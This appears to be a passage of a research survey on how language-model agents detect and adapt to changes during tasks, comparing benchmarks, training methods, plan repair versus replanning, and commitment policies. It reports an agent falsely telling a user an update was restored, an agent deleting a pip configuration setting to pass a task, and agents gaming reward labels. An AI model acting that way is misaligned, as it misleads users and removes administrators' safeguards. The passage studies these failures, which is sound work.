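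The lack of a final check is a reason to add verification as a fifth step. One of AGNI's tasks shows how an agent can get everything else nearly right but miss this step. Kimi-2.6 had to restore a lost update to a biography using Git, a program that tracks versions of files. AGNI had set Git to reuse an earlier decision to keep the old biography. In one run, Kimi-2.6 read the old text and recognised that Git had kept it, but it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and told the user it had restored the update.

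### Loud and silent failures

A change is harder to spot when the tool returns something that looks normal. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that use simulated tools. Each task has one version without faults and four versions with different kinds of fault. A tool marked to fail returns either an error, such as "404 not found", or a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative stock count. Either kind of failure can affect a single call, so that a retry would fix it, or last for the rest of the run.

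Half of the trials with faults included a prompt that warned of possible tool failures and suggested ways to recover. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by two of the newest models in the test. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.3%.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
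| Error, one call | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error, lasting | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong answer, one call | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answer, lasting | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled a brief, visible error with almost no disruption. Silent faults remained much harder to handle. Across all nine models, agents given the warning recovered from 81% of brief errors but only about 28% of brief wrong answers. When the faults were lasting, they recovered from 38% of errors and about 18% of wrong answers.

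The warning helped far more here than the reminder to re-check the source helped Claude Opus 5 in the clinic-booking test. This is probably because an agent can tell that a negative stock count is wrong by inspecting its answer more carefully. An outdated clinic page looks just like a current one, so the agent can catch the problem only by reading the page again.

ToolMaze's agents mostly fail to recognise a fault, whereas AGNI's agents usually recognise a change but differ in how well they diagnose it, probably because the two tests are designed differently. AGNI keeps a change only if it breaks the original solution, and the result is often an error message or an obviously missing file. ToolMaze's silent faults give the agent an answer that it can carry into the next step without any trouble. The shop's late orders are closer to these silent faults.

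Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models. For every tenfold increase in size, success when there were no faults rose by 17.9 percentage points, while recovery from faults rose by only 4.9. They conclude that agents do not learn to recover through scaling alone. This is weak evidence for a trend, because the six models come from several companies and differ in training as well as size. But the finding fits AGNI's result that strong performance on ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of adaptation.

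### Constraints that appear when a plan breaks them

Sometimes an agent must revise its plan because it discovers a constraint that existed from the start. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Each task has hidden constraints from the world ("there is no iron at home") and from the user, such as a worry about tools that produce high heat. The agent proposes a plan in writing and learns about a constraint only when the plan violates it. It then proposes new plans until one satisfies every constraint, or until it runs out of turns or stops making progress. In the main test, each task had about 20 constraints of each kind.

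GPT-5 did best, solving 67.8% of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34.5%. A solution had to satisfy the constraints and get good ratings for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a plan that satisfied every constraint in 91.2% of tasks, so most of its failures were plans that met the constraints but were rated too low. An agent can focus so much on obstacles that it neglects the goal.

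Forgetting was only a small part of the problem. Repeating all the known constraints at every turn raised the share of tasks solved by less than 3 percentage points for three of the four models tested. Telling models which quality ratings their plans had failed raised it by about 10 points, but the share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell by roughly 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. The models fixed the reported fault but broke parts of the plan that had been sound. In the shop, an agent adding steps to rescue the late orders could make the same kind of mistake by switching off the colleague's program, which the owner had ruled out at the start.

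Nobody carries out these plans, so proposing a bad one does no harm. A live agent that discovers a constraint by violating it may already have caused the harm the constraint was meant to prevent.

### Training agents to adapt

Training on ordinary tasks does little to help agents adapt. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model of about eight billion parameters, with reinforcement learning that rewarded attempts that passed the grader. They varied the training tasks and tested the trained models on held-out pairs from Endless Terminals.

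| Training | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same pairs, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

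Replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks, with almost no loss of success on the originals. In the last row, the agent also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The benefit of paired tasks carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with paired tasks. Training on pairs raised a larger model's success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks from 24.6% to 35.5% (Qwen3-14B).

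Rewarding the labels worked less well. One scheme gave agents extra credit for trying new fixes after an action labelled as diagnosis or revision, without checking whether the diagnosis was correct. The agents then used those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but their commands failed more than twice as often, and success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The best of three such schemes reached 38.8% success, barely more than rewarding success alone.

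Hui and colleagues instead cleaned up the training examples. They had a language model edit successful runs to remove blind retries, add checks of the current state after an event, and make sure that each run ended with verification. Training on these runs, followed by reinforcement learning, raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on STT-Arena from 10.6% to 27.2%. That is still well below Claude Opus 4.6's 35.4%, although the paper's abstract describes the model as outperforming frontier models.

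More than two-fifths of its gain came from the 30 impossible tasks, where its score rose from 10.0% to 64.4%, the highest of any model in the test. It also improved on the solvable tasks at every level of difficulty, which suggests that it was not just giving up too readily. Recognising when to stop may be one of the easier parts of adaptation to teach. But both projects trained small models, so it is uncertain how much the same methods would improve the strongest ones.

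### What a success rate leaves out

None of the models in these tests is newer than July 2026, so the absolute scores probably already understate what current systems can do. A more lasting limitation is that most of the tests measure only whether the agent completed the task, not what it damaged along the way.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a successful run can include harmful actions or break operating rules. In one AGNI task, the agent must repair pip, the Python package installer, on a machine with a setting that stops pip from searching for packages. In the run that passed, the agent deleted the setting. The setting was only an obstacle in the experiment, but on a company's server an administrator might have added it to keep out unapproved software, and the grader would still give the same score.

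Some tests come closer to measuring harm. *STT-Arena* checks the final state of a solvable task against a list of conditions, so it can detect damage that the list covers. In *Gaia2*, a program compares every action that changes something with the actions that human annotators expected. One unwanted email is enough to fail a scenario, so it counts the same as a serious loss of data.

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) kept a running tally of penalties as agents crossed a grid to collect keys and reach a door while hazards spread, conditions shifted and the agents' own movements became less reliable. On the largest grid, GPT-5.2 won 26% of games and GPT-5 mini won 30%, but GPT-5.2 incurred far larger penalties in the games it won. Its average score in those games was −28.3, compared with −2.2 for GPT-5 mini. These averages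 exclude lost games, where the worst damage may have occurred.

The shop's agent might stop after step five and report the late orders accurately, or it might delete the old database and then crash before closing the account. Both runs would get a completion score of zero, although the owner could recover from the first and would permanently lose orders in the second. *STT-Arena* and ToolMaze give credit for stopping, but only when the task has become impossible, and the shop's task is still possible.

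## Repairing the old plan or making a new one

Once an agent knows what has changed, it has to decide how much of its plan to keep. Planning researchers have compared repair with replanning mainly on speed and on how much of the old plan each preserves. Both affect safety, though neither measures it directly. Slow revision can cause the agent to miss a deadline, and needless changes can disrupt arrangements that other people have made.

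### Measuring how much a plan changes

Plan stability is how little a revised plan differs from the plan it replaces. To measure it, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, counted the actions that appear in only one of the two plans:

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

where π is the old plan, π′ is the new one, and π \ π′ is the set of actions in π that π′ lacks. A lower number means a more stable revision.

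After step five, the shop's plan has three actions left: email the customers, delete the old database and close the account. A repair that keeps all three and adds four (redirect the marketplace program, copy the late orders, compare the records, make a fresh backup) has a distance of 4. Cancelling the deletion and the closure has a distance of 2. Continuing the old plan unchanged has a distance of 0, but it destroys the late orders. Stability is therefore useful only for choosing among plans that work.

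One reason to keep a revised plan close to the original is that somebody has to check it. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, gives the example of a planetary rover, whose revised plan must satisfy mission controllers on Earth and pass mechanical and electrical checks on board. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) point out in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* that large changes after a trivial disruption also confuse users.

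Which differences between the old and new plans should count depends on who needs to know about them. In *The Metrics Matter!*, Talamadupula and colleagues note that a supervisor may want every difference explained, while other agents need to know only which actions the new plan drops, since they may have been relying on those. If only dropped actions count, a plan can grow to any length and still be rated as equally stable.

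Both counts ignore order. A plan that copies the late orders and then deletes the old database contains the same actions as one that deletes the database first, so the distance between them is zero. The counts also treat all substitutions alike. Goldman and colleagues observe that sending a second truck down the same road counts as much as sending a boat. They prefer a measure based on how much space a compression program saves by compressing the two plans together. Another option is to compare causal links, which record which action supplies a condition that a later action needs. That would distinguish the two shop plans, because the copy needs the database that the deletion removes.

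### Why reuse is no cheaper in the worst case

Changing a few steps of an old plan is not guaranteed to take less work than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved this in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* by analyzing how the difficulty of making and modifying plans grows with the size of the problem. They used a simple version of STRIPS planning, in which every condition is either true or false.

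If planning from scratch is hard, adapting an old plan must be hard too, even when the new problem differs from the old one by a single goal. Suppose there were a fast way to adapt a plan after such a small change. A planner could then start with an empty plan for an empty list of goals and add the real goals one at a time, adapting the plan after each. Twenty goals would take twenty fast adaptations, so planning from scratch would be fast too. The same result holds when the problems differ by one fact about the starting state, which is the situation of an agent whose world has changed.

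Nebel and Koehler also showed that trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can turn an easy problem into a hard one. They built a family of problems that a planner can solve quickly from scratch but that become NP-complete when the new plan must keep at least a certain number of the old steps. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

Their construction works roughly like a panel of switches. Each of m yes-or-no questions has a "yes" switch and a "no" switch, and all the switches start on. The old plan turns every switch off and then carries out m + 1 set-up steps that make a series of checks possible. Nothing can turn a switch back on. In the new task, at least one switch in each pair must stay on, and each check passes only if at least one switch from a certain list is on.

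Making a new plan is easy, because the planner can leave every switch on and all the checks will pass. But a planner that may drop no more than m old steps has to leave exactly one switch on in each pair. It cannot run the checks early, because that would mean dropping all m + 1 set-up steps. Each choice of switch stands for a yes or no answer to one question, and finding a set of answers that passes every check is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

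Nebel and Koehler concluded that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only when dropping a planned step itself has a downside. In their experiments, one system for reusing plans sometimes took more than five times as long to modify an old plan as to make a new one. Another saved time on tasks with email commands but lost time on every task that involved stacking blocks, largely because it had to match the objects in the stored plan to those in the new problem. An agent repairing its own plan partway through a task doesn't need to do this matching, since the objects are the same.

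### Why repair is often faster anyway

Fox and colleagues compared replanning from scratch with a version of LPG that adapts the old plan. LPG is a planner that searches by making local changes to a candidate plan. Adapting the old plan was more efficient and produced plans closer to the original. But they tested only changes to the goals or the starting state, made before execution began.

Goldman and colleagues extended LPG's repair method to handle changes partway through a plan and also tested their own repair method, SHOPFixer. They used problems from three standard planning domains: Openstacks (filling factory orders), Rovers (collecting data on another planet) and Satellite (scheduling observations). In each run, a random event, such as a failed shipment or a lost rock sample, broke a condition that the rest of the plan depended on.

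With both SHOPFixer and LPG, repairing the plan kept it closer to the original than replanning did. Repair with SHOPFixer also saved substantial time, but LPG's repairs were clearly faster only in Openstacks. In Rovers, repairing and replanning both took about 0.02 seconds on most problems, so repair could save almost no time.

These results are compatible with the worst-case theorems, which rule out a method that is fast on every problem but don't measure how often the bad problems come up. In most of these tests, a single event broke a few conditions and much of the old plan still worked, so a search that started from the old plan was already close to a solution. Nebel and Koehler themselves thought it reasonable to start the search from an old plan. Their result about keeping as many steps as possible doesn't apply to LPG or SHOPFixer, since neither guarantees that it will keep as many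 as possible.

Talamadupula and colleagues tested the effect of requiring a revised plan to resemble the old one, separately from the effect of reusing the old search. Their planner revised plans for 48 simulated warehouse problems, keeping as close as possible to the old actions but reusing none of its earlier work. This took orders of magnitude longer than planning from scratch without the similarity requirement. Repair seems to be fast because it starts from the earlier search, while requiring a similar plan slows planning.

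### Repairing a plan made of tasks and subtasks

Many planners build a plan from the top down. They have a library of methods, each of which is a recipe for breaking one kind of task into smaller ones, and they apply these until they are left with single actions. The resulting plan is a tree, and planners call the approach hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. The shop's plan might look like this:

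- Move the orders
  - Fill the new database: back up, create, copy, check the counts (steps 1–4)
  - Switch over: point the shop at the new database, email customers (steps 5–6)
  - Retire the old system: delete the database, close the account (steps 7–8)

The tree helps with repair because it shows which steps belong together. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, describe an algorithm called IPyHOPPER that works as follows:

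1. Find the action that has failed, or that would fail in the current state.
2. Go up to the task that produced this action, and look for another way to carry out the task from the current state.
3. If there is none, go up to the next enclosing task and try again, as far as the top of the tree if necessary.
4. Put the new steps in place of the old ones and simulate the rest of the plan. If another action fails, repeat the process from that action.
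5. Stop when the simulation reaches the end of the plan, or when even the top task has no method that works.

In the shop, the email in step six is the first action to fail, because some customers' orders are not visible in the new system. Suppose the library has a second method for the enclosing task, "Switch over", which points the shop at the new database, redirects any other programs, copies the orders they wrote in the meantime, compares the records, and emails customers. Pointing the shop at the new database again does no harm. In the simulation, every order is then in the new database and nothing is using the old one, so "Retire the old system" can stay unchanged.

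If the library has no second method, the algorithm widens the repair to the whole move. This is more dangerous because IPyHOPPER retries a failed task from its beginning, so retrying a larger task may repeat more completed work. Like PLANEX, it could copy the old database again and erase customers' newer orders.

### Three definitions of a repair

Zaidins and colleagues compared IPyHOPPER with SHOPFixer and a third algorithm they call REWRITE. SHOPFixer records causal links while it plans, so after a disruption it can find the first task that has lost a condition it needs and go straight back to the relevant decision. IPyHOPPER instead undoes its choices one at a time. REWRITE turns the repair into a new planning problem whose solution must begin with exactly the actions already carried out. It plans the rest without trying to stay close to the old plan.

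The algorithms differ in what they accept as a repair. Suppose a task breaks down into actions a, b and c, and after b the agent can no longer do c. If another method does the same task with a′, b′ and c′, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer will accept the sequence a, b, a′, b′, c′. REWRITE will reject it unless the method library could have produced that whole sequence. In one satellite problem, an instrument lost its calibration just before an observation. The other two algorithms calibrated it again, but REWRITE found no repair because no method in the library calibrated twice without an observation in between. This strictness looks needless for a satellite but could be useful for the shop, where a plan that copies the whole database twice would be acceptable only if someone had written a method that allowed it.

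SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER also differ in how they handle conditions that belong to a task instead of a single action. Suppose the task "Retire the old system" requires the owner's approval but the delete command within it doesn't, and the owner withdraws approval after the agent has made its plan. SHOPFixer checks the conditions of enclosing tasks, so it would detect the withdrawal. IPyHOPPER checks only whether each action can run, so it could leave the deletion in the plan. IPyHOPPER therefore allows every repair that SHOPFixer can find, as well as some that SHOPFixer rules out.

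The researchers ran 20 Satellite, 20 Rovers and 30 Openstacks problems in 50 rounds, with one random disruption per run and a 300-second limit.

| Domain | IPyHOPPER | SHOPFixer | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Solved all | Solved all | Solved 60–85% |
| Rovers | 97 failures, 78 of them timeouts | 35 failures, 3 of them timeouts | 99 failures, 2 of them timeouts |
| Openstacks | Solved nearly all, all failures timeouts | Solved all | Solved all |

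IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest on easy problems because it does no extra bookkeeping. On harder ones, SHOPFixer's records helped. On the last Rovers problem, SHOPFixer succeeded every time and IPyHOPPER only 36% of the time. REWRITE rarely ran out of time in Rovers, but it often proved that no repair existed under its strict definition. It was also the slowest, although the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because the researchers had to write their own version and its inventors had not tried to make it efficient.

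None of these algorithms guarantees the most stable repair. REWRITE isn't designed for stability. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer start with a small part of the tree, but the first solution they find there may change more than it needs to. To guarantee the most stable repair, a planner has to minimise the change from the old plan. One way to set this up is the method of Talamadupula and colleagues, which adds an optional goal for keeping each action in the old plan and a penalty for leaving it out. A planner that always finds the lowest total penalty would then drop as few old actions as possible. If that plan still looked very different from the old one, the owner would know that the change in the world required it and that the planner had not missed a smaller fix. Optimally stable repair can take much longer, though, and the guarantee covers only the chosen measure, so if the measure ignores order,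 the new plan may reorder the old actions more than it needs to.

### Three ways to revise a trip

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared replanning, hierarchical repair and editing by a language model on the same set of disrupted trips. For each case, the method was given a traveller's request, an itinerary the traveller had accepted, and one or more bookings that were no longer available.

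Five hundred cases had a single disruption. In 375 of them, a flight, an optional hotel or an optional attraction became unavailable, but a valid new itinerary existed. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on a particular hotel that was now unavailable, so the correct response was to report that the request had become impossible. Another 200 cases combined two or three disruptions, and all had a solution.

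For full replanning, a language model read the request and listed its requirements, then a fixed program used the constraint solver Z3 to build a complete itinerary. The program did not optimize for similarity to the old itinerary. Hierarchical repair used IPyHOPPER and no language model. For local editing, a language model could add, replace or delete items in the old itinerary and had a few rounds to correct its work. The table shows the results for single disruptions. The last two columns cover only successful repairs.

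| Method | Overall success | Solvable trips repaired | Impossible trips refused | Average edits | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 90.1% | 68.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 88.5% | 98.4% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
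| Local editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 1.0 | 92% |
| Local editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 73.3% | 48.0% | 1.0 | 92% |

Replanning with Gemini and hierarchical repair succeeded about equally often, in 485 and 484 cases. But after the loss of one booking, replanning changed about a third of the trip, while successful repairs usually changed only the lost item. In the 346 solvable cases where both methods succeeded, replanning averaged 6.8 edits and repair averaged 1.0, so the gap wasn't due to the methods succeeding on different trips.

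With DeepSeek, replanning repaired 20 more of the solvable trips than local editing did, but it recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible ones, while local editing recognised all of them. The scoring counts crashes, timeouts and invalid itineraries as the same kind of failure, so the figures don't show how often a traveller would have received a plausible itinerary that broke the request.

Compound disruptions widened the gap in success between the methods:

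| Method | Success | Average edits | Itinerary kept | Median time | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% | 4.5 s | 1,594 |
| Replanning, DeepSeek | 85.5% | 9.1 | 57% | 2.6 s | 1,086 |
| Replanning, Qwen | 84.0% | 9.0 | 57% | 4.1 s | 1,173 |
| Hierarchical repair | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% | 2.3 s | 0 |
| Local editing, Gemini | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% | 30.8 s | 67,631 |
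| Local editing, DeepSeek | 75.5% | 2.2 | 87% | 12.3 s | 34,843 |
| Local editing, Qwen | 67.0% | 2.2 | 86% | 16.8 s | 39,182 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers charge by their number.)

Even for single disruptions, local editing used about 19,000 to 24,000 tokens per case, compared with roughly 900 to 1,400 for replanning. Hierarchical repair was usually quick, but in 12 of the 200 compound cases it ran until the 300-second limit, which raised its average time to 20 seconds. An agent with a deadline would need a fallback for those cases.

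When a flight and a hotel both became unavailable, local editing with Gemini repaired 46 of 50 trips. When an attraction also closed, it repaired 19 of 50. The groups used different itineraries, which the researchers didn't match for difficulty, so the number of disruptions may not explain the drop.

Other confounds make it hard to conclude that repair itself preserves more than replanning. IPyHOPPER could choose replacements only for the lost items, so its low number of edits was partly a result of its design. The replanner was not designed to preserve anything, and a version with a penalty for changes might have kept much more. The methods also differed in the feedback they received and the number of attempts they allowed. The researchers reran 283 of the DeepSeek editing cases after the DeepSeek account ran out of credit, and 43 of the Gemini ones after errors. They also lacked the raw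 records for local editing with Qwen.

The study's biggest limitation for a task already under way is that none of its travellers had set off. The shop's agent has already redirected its customers, so a new plan has to fit what it has done as well as what it still intends to do. The study also leaves out the cost of each change. Swapping one museum for another may cost nothing, while giving up a non-refundable hotel to fit the solver's arrangement could cost more than the original disruption.

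### Whether staying close to the old plan is safer

An old plan can contain precautions whose purpose the agent doesn't know. Suppose the owner insisted on a backup because of a previous accident but never wrote down the reason. A planner that starts over with only the goal of getting every order into the new database might leave out the backup, since the goal doesn't require one. Repairing the old plan would normally keep the backup. Another reason to limit changes is that language models may break sound parts of a plan when they rewrite it to fix a reported fault, as they often did in the household tasks of Liu and colleagues.

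Repair can also preserve a dangerous step, because a repair algorithm changes only what its list of conditions shows to be broken. Nobody listed the gift-card balances, for example, so the deletion in step seven would pass every check and stay in the plan. A planner starting afresh would work from the same incomplete list, so it wouldn't account for the balances either. But it would include the deletion only if the goal required it, and the owner's real goal of having every order in one reliable place doesn't.

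Human review may not catch the mistake if the reviewer sees only what has changed. The owner would be asked to approve four sensible new steps, and the deletion would not be among them. A small revision is quicker to review, but it also draws attention away from unchanged steps whose circumstances have changed. The agent should show the owner any step as destructive as deleting a database again, even if its wording is identical.

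Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a revision lets other people down. The warehouse experiment by Talamadupula and colleagues tested this directly. Robots carried packages from shelves to packing stations, and the researchers disrupted the plans by making packages fall off or vehicles break down. The planner then revised the plans in three ways: by restarting, by keeping as many of the old actions as possible, and by trying to keep the promises that the old plan had created, such as delivering a certain package to a certain packer. (The paper calls these promises commitments, a word that can also mean an agent's disposition to keep its own plan.)

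The revisions that stayed closest to the old actions generally broke the most promises, even more than plans made from scratch. The researchers give two explanations. The few actions that changed may have been the ones other agents were relying on, and some of the unchanged actions no longer had the same results in the changed warehouse. For example, a forklift can make its planned trip to the packing station, but if the package fell off on the way, the packer has nothing to pack.

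The experiment counted a promise whenever a forklift held a package or a package was on a transport, even if nobody was depending on it, and penalized every broken promise equally. The results may therefore exaggerate how often a plan similar to the old one would break a promise that someone was depending on. They still show that similarity to the old plan and broken promises need to be measured separately.

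In the shop, suppose the agent has told the colleague that the old database will stay readable until Friday, so that the colleague can finish a monthly report. A revised plan with the same actions could delete the database on Wednesday, which would break the promise even though the plan's distance from the old one is zero. Replacing the deletion with a move to a read-only archive would give a distance of 2, but the colleague could finish the report.

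An agent that records the promise as a separate condition can find the second plan, because keeping the promise then counts in that plan's favor. The penalty for breaking the promise should reflect what the colleague would lose, and should usually be much larger than the penalty for changing a step that nobody else relies on. The agent can then use similarity to the old plan to choose among plans that keep the promises and whose steps, old and new, all still pass their checks.

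## How firmly an agent should keep to its plan

Before repairing or replacing its plan, an agent has to decide to reconsider it. A live system is always changing, so an agent that reconsidered after every change would finish very little. But if it never reconsidered, it would delete the shop's late orders. Commitment is an agent's disposition to keep its plan unless it has a strong enough reason to reconsider.

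### Plans as settled questions

Much of the work on commitment in artificial agents starts from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he writes that plans settle practical questions about the future. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday stops asking whether to fly that day and asks how to get to the airport. If they also plan to meet a friend that afternoon, they can ignore the afternoon limousine to the airport because it conflicts with the meeting.

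Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons for settling such questions early. Deliberation takes time, which may be short when the moment to act arrives. A person's plans also have to fit with each other and with the plans of other people, such as a spouse who will meet the flight. A traveller who kept reopening the question would lose both benefits.

Some news obliges an agent to reconsider, such as learning that it cannot do what it planned. Other news, such as a further reason in favour of the plan, gives it no cause to. The difficult cases lie in between. Bratman imagines someone who chose the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets are dearer than expected, though still affordable. There are three possibilities:

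- Reconsidering would not change the decision.
- It would change the decision, but the gain would be smaller than the cost of reconsidering.
- It would change the decision, and the gain would be larger than the cost.

Reconsidering is worthwhile only in the third case, but the theatregoer can't be sure which case it is without reconsidering. Bratman answers that people rely on habits, and that a habit is reasonable if its long-run results are good enough. So it can be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped after more thought. Reconsidering a plan takes time, and it can also mean reconsidering other plans that depend on it. If the shop's owner has booked extra warehouse staff for the day of the switch, moving the switch means rearranging the staffing as well.

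As an exception, Bratman says a person should reconsider a plan if the benefits of dropping it obviously outweigh the drawbacks and they have no special reason to distrust their own judgment. He suggests that the designer of an artificial agent could reasonably leave this exception out, because a designer only has to choose the policy with the best long-run results, and that policy might hold the agent to its plan even in an obvious case. The exception seems worth including for an agent that can delete databases. But the condition about distrust matters more for such an agent than for a theatregoer, because anyone who can send it messages can try to make dropping a safeguard look obviously right.

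Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, separates reconsidering a plan from revising it, since an agent may reopen a question and reach the same answer. He discusses a design by Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack in which a filter discards options that conflict with the current plan, and an override lets a few of them through for full consideration. The override has to use much less computation than the thinking it triggers, or the agent might as well think everything through every time. A test that simple will sometimes trigger needless reconsideration and sometimes miss cases that need it. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when an alternative looks valuable enough on a single feature that takes almost no effort to assess. The shop's agent could use a similar test as a warning, by looking up the time of the latest write to the old database. A recent write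 would be a reason to reconsider the deletion, though the agent would still have to work out what to do.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld*, by Pollack and Marc Ringuette, describes a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes appear and old ones vanish. Their agent reconsidered its target only if another hole was worth more by at least a set margin. With a margin of 20 points, an agent heading for a 50-point hole would ignore one worth 60 but consider switching to one worth 80.

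Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler Tileworld to compare three kinds of agent. A cautious agent reconsidered its plan at every tick, a bold one only after finishing its current plan, and a third after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time confirming choices that were still right. Cautious agents did best when the world changed very fast, because a bold agent could walk all the way to a hole that had already disappeared.

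The balance also depends on how long planning takes. A bold agent gains by spending less time planning, so its advantage shrinks as planning gets faster. If planning took no time, a cautious agent could reconsider at every tick without falling behind. The slower planning is, the faster the world has to change before the cautious agent's fresher information makes up for the delay.

Cariani objects to using a clock as the trigger, because an agent should reconsider when the world or its own aims change, and time can pass without either changing. Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons later proposed a Tileworld rule that responds to change. The agent divides its average distance from the squares of the grid by its estimate of how many new holes have appeared, and keeps its target if the target is closer than the result. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, it would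 keep a target four steps away and reconsider one seven steps away. Cariani points out that this rule ignores how many points the holes are worth.

Agents in Tileworld can't do any damage, so the worst result of a bad policy is a low score. In the shop, a needless check of the old database takes one query, but missing a necessary one could lose every late order. The agent can be bold while it copies records, but it should be cautious before it deletes them, even if the database rarely changes.

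### How often language-model agents replan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote a new plan while playing the survival game Crafter and while searching a network it could see only in part. In different sets of 100 runs, the model planned before every action, at fixed intervals, or never. It did best in both environments when it planned at an intermediate frequency.

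The researchers think constant planning did worse because it made the agent unstable, switching between slightly different plans before any of them had produced results. Lost time cannot explain the result, because the environments paused while the model planned. In the network search, the agent that planned before every action retraced its steps most often. Asking the model to plan only when necessary was unreliable, because it tended to plan either always or never. Training it when to plan worked better. An eight-billion-parameter model with this training scored slightly higher in Crafter than the 70-billion-parameter model without it (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens.

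There is also evidence for planning at every step. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that a trained eight-billion-parameter model did best on simple grid tasks when it updated its plan before each action. Updating every five actions cut its success rate by about 15% and lengthened the average run to 24.5 steps, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two. The researchers had trained this model to update at every step, which may explain part of the difference. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that includes robots, describes the right interval as an open question and suggests that it probably varies.

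Agents also differ in how much they assume when they plan. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. Conservative agents planned only as far as their observations allowed. Aggressive agents filled the gaps with assumptions, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned only when the environment rejected an action. In one test, the agent had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected.

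The two approaches solved similar shares of the problems. When aggressive agents received accurate statistics about which rooms are usually next to each other, they made about 40% fewer calls to the language model than conservative ones. Without the statistics, they saved few calls. Aggressive agents had more failed actions in both cases, though on household tasks one conservative design failed more often than its aggressive counterpart. Huang and colleagues recommend the conservative approach where failures are costly or irreversible, as in running a laboratory protocol.

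In their simulations a rejected action changes nothing, so the agent can try again. Real failures can be worse, and some never produce a rejection. The shop's database would accept the delete command, so an agent that reconsiders only after a rejection would delete the late orders.

The same caution applies to the token savings reported in other work. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) finds that agents answering questions from data were as accurate when they made a full plan and revised it on demand as when they planned one step at a time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that the full-plan approach used two to three times fewer tokens. The tasks were well-defined lookups, and the researchers expect step-by-step planning to be preferable in more uncertain settings.

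An agent also needs a record of what would allow it to stop following its plan. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a task field in an agent's software is a commitment only if the system records why the commitment is still active and which event permits the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. In the shop, the entry for step seven might read "delete because nothing uses the old database; suspend if anything writes to it".

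### Choosing by the depth of the damage

In a November 2026 paper, Tewari bases the choice between repair, replanning and abandonment on how much of the plan is damaged. The damage is measured by effective depth, d, which is the share of the remaining actions that are broken or depend, directly or indirectly, on a broken one. If two of a plan's 30 remaining actions break and seven others depend on them, d = 9/30 = 0.3.

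Each response has a payoff:

- Repair: U_R(d) = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ δ_R(d) n
- Replan: U_P = V − c_P − σ δ_P n
- Abandon: U_A = W

V is the value of completing the task by the best plan available from the present state, and n is the number of actions left. Repairing damage d uses resources worth c_R(d) and produces a plan that is worse than the best one by Δ(d). Replanning uses resources worth c_P, whatever the damage. Per action in the plan, repair introduces a plan distance of δ_R(d) and replanning introduces δ_P. The stability penalty σ is the loss that each unit of this distance causes to the people and other agents who rely on the old plan. W is the value of giving up or handing the task to a person.

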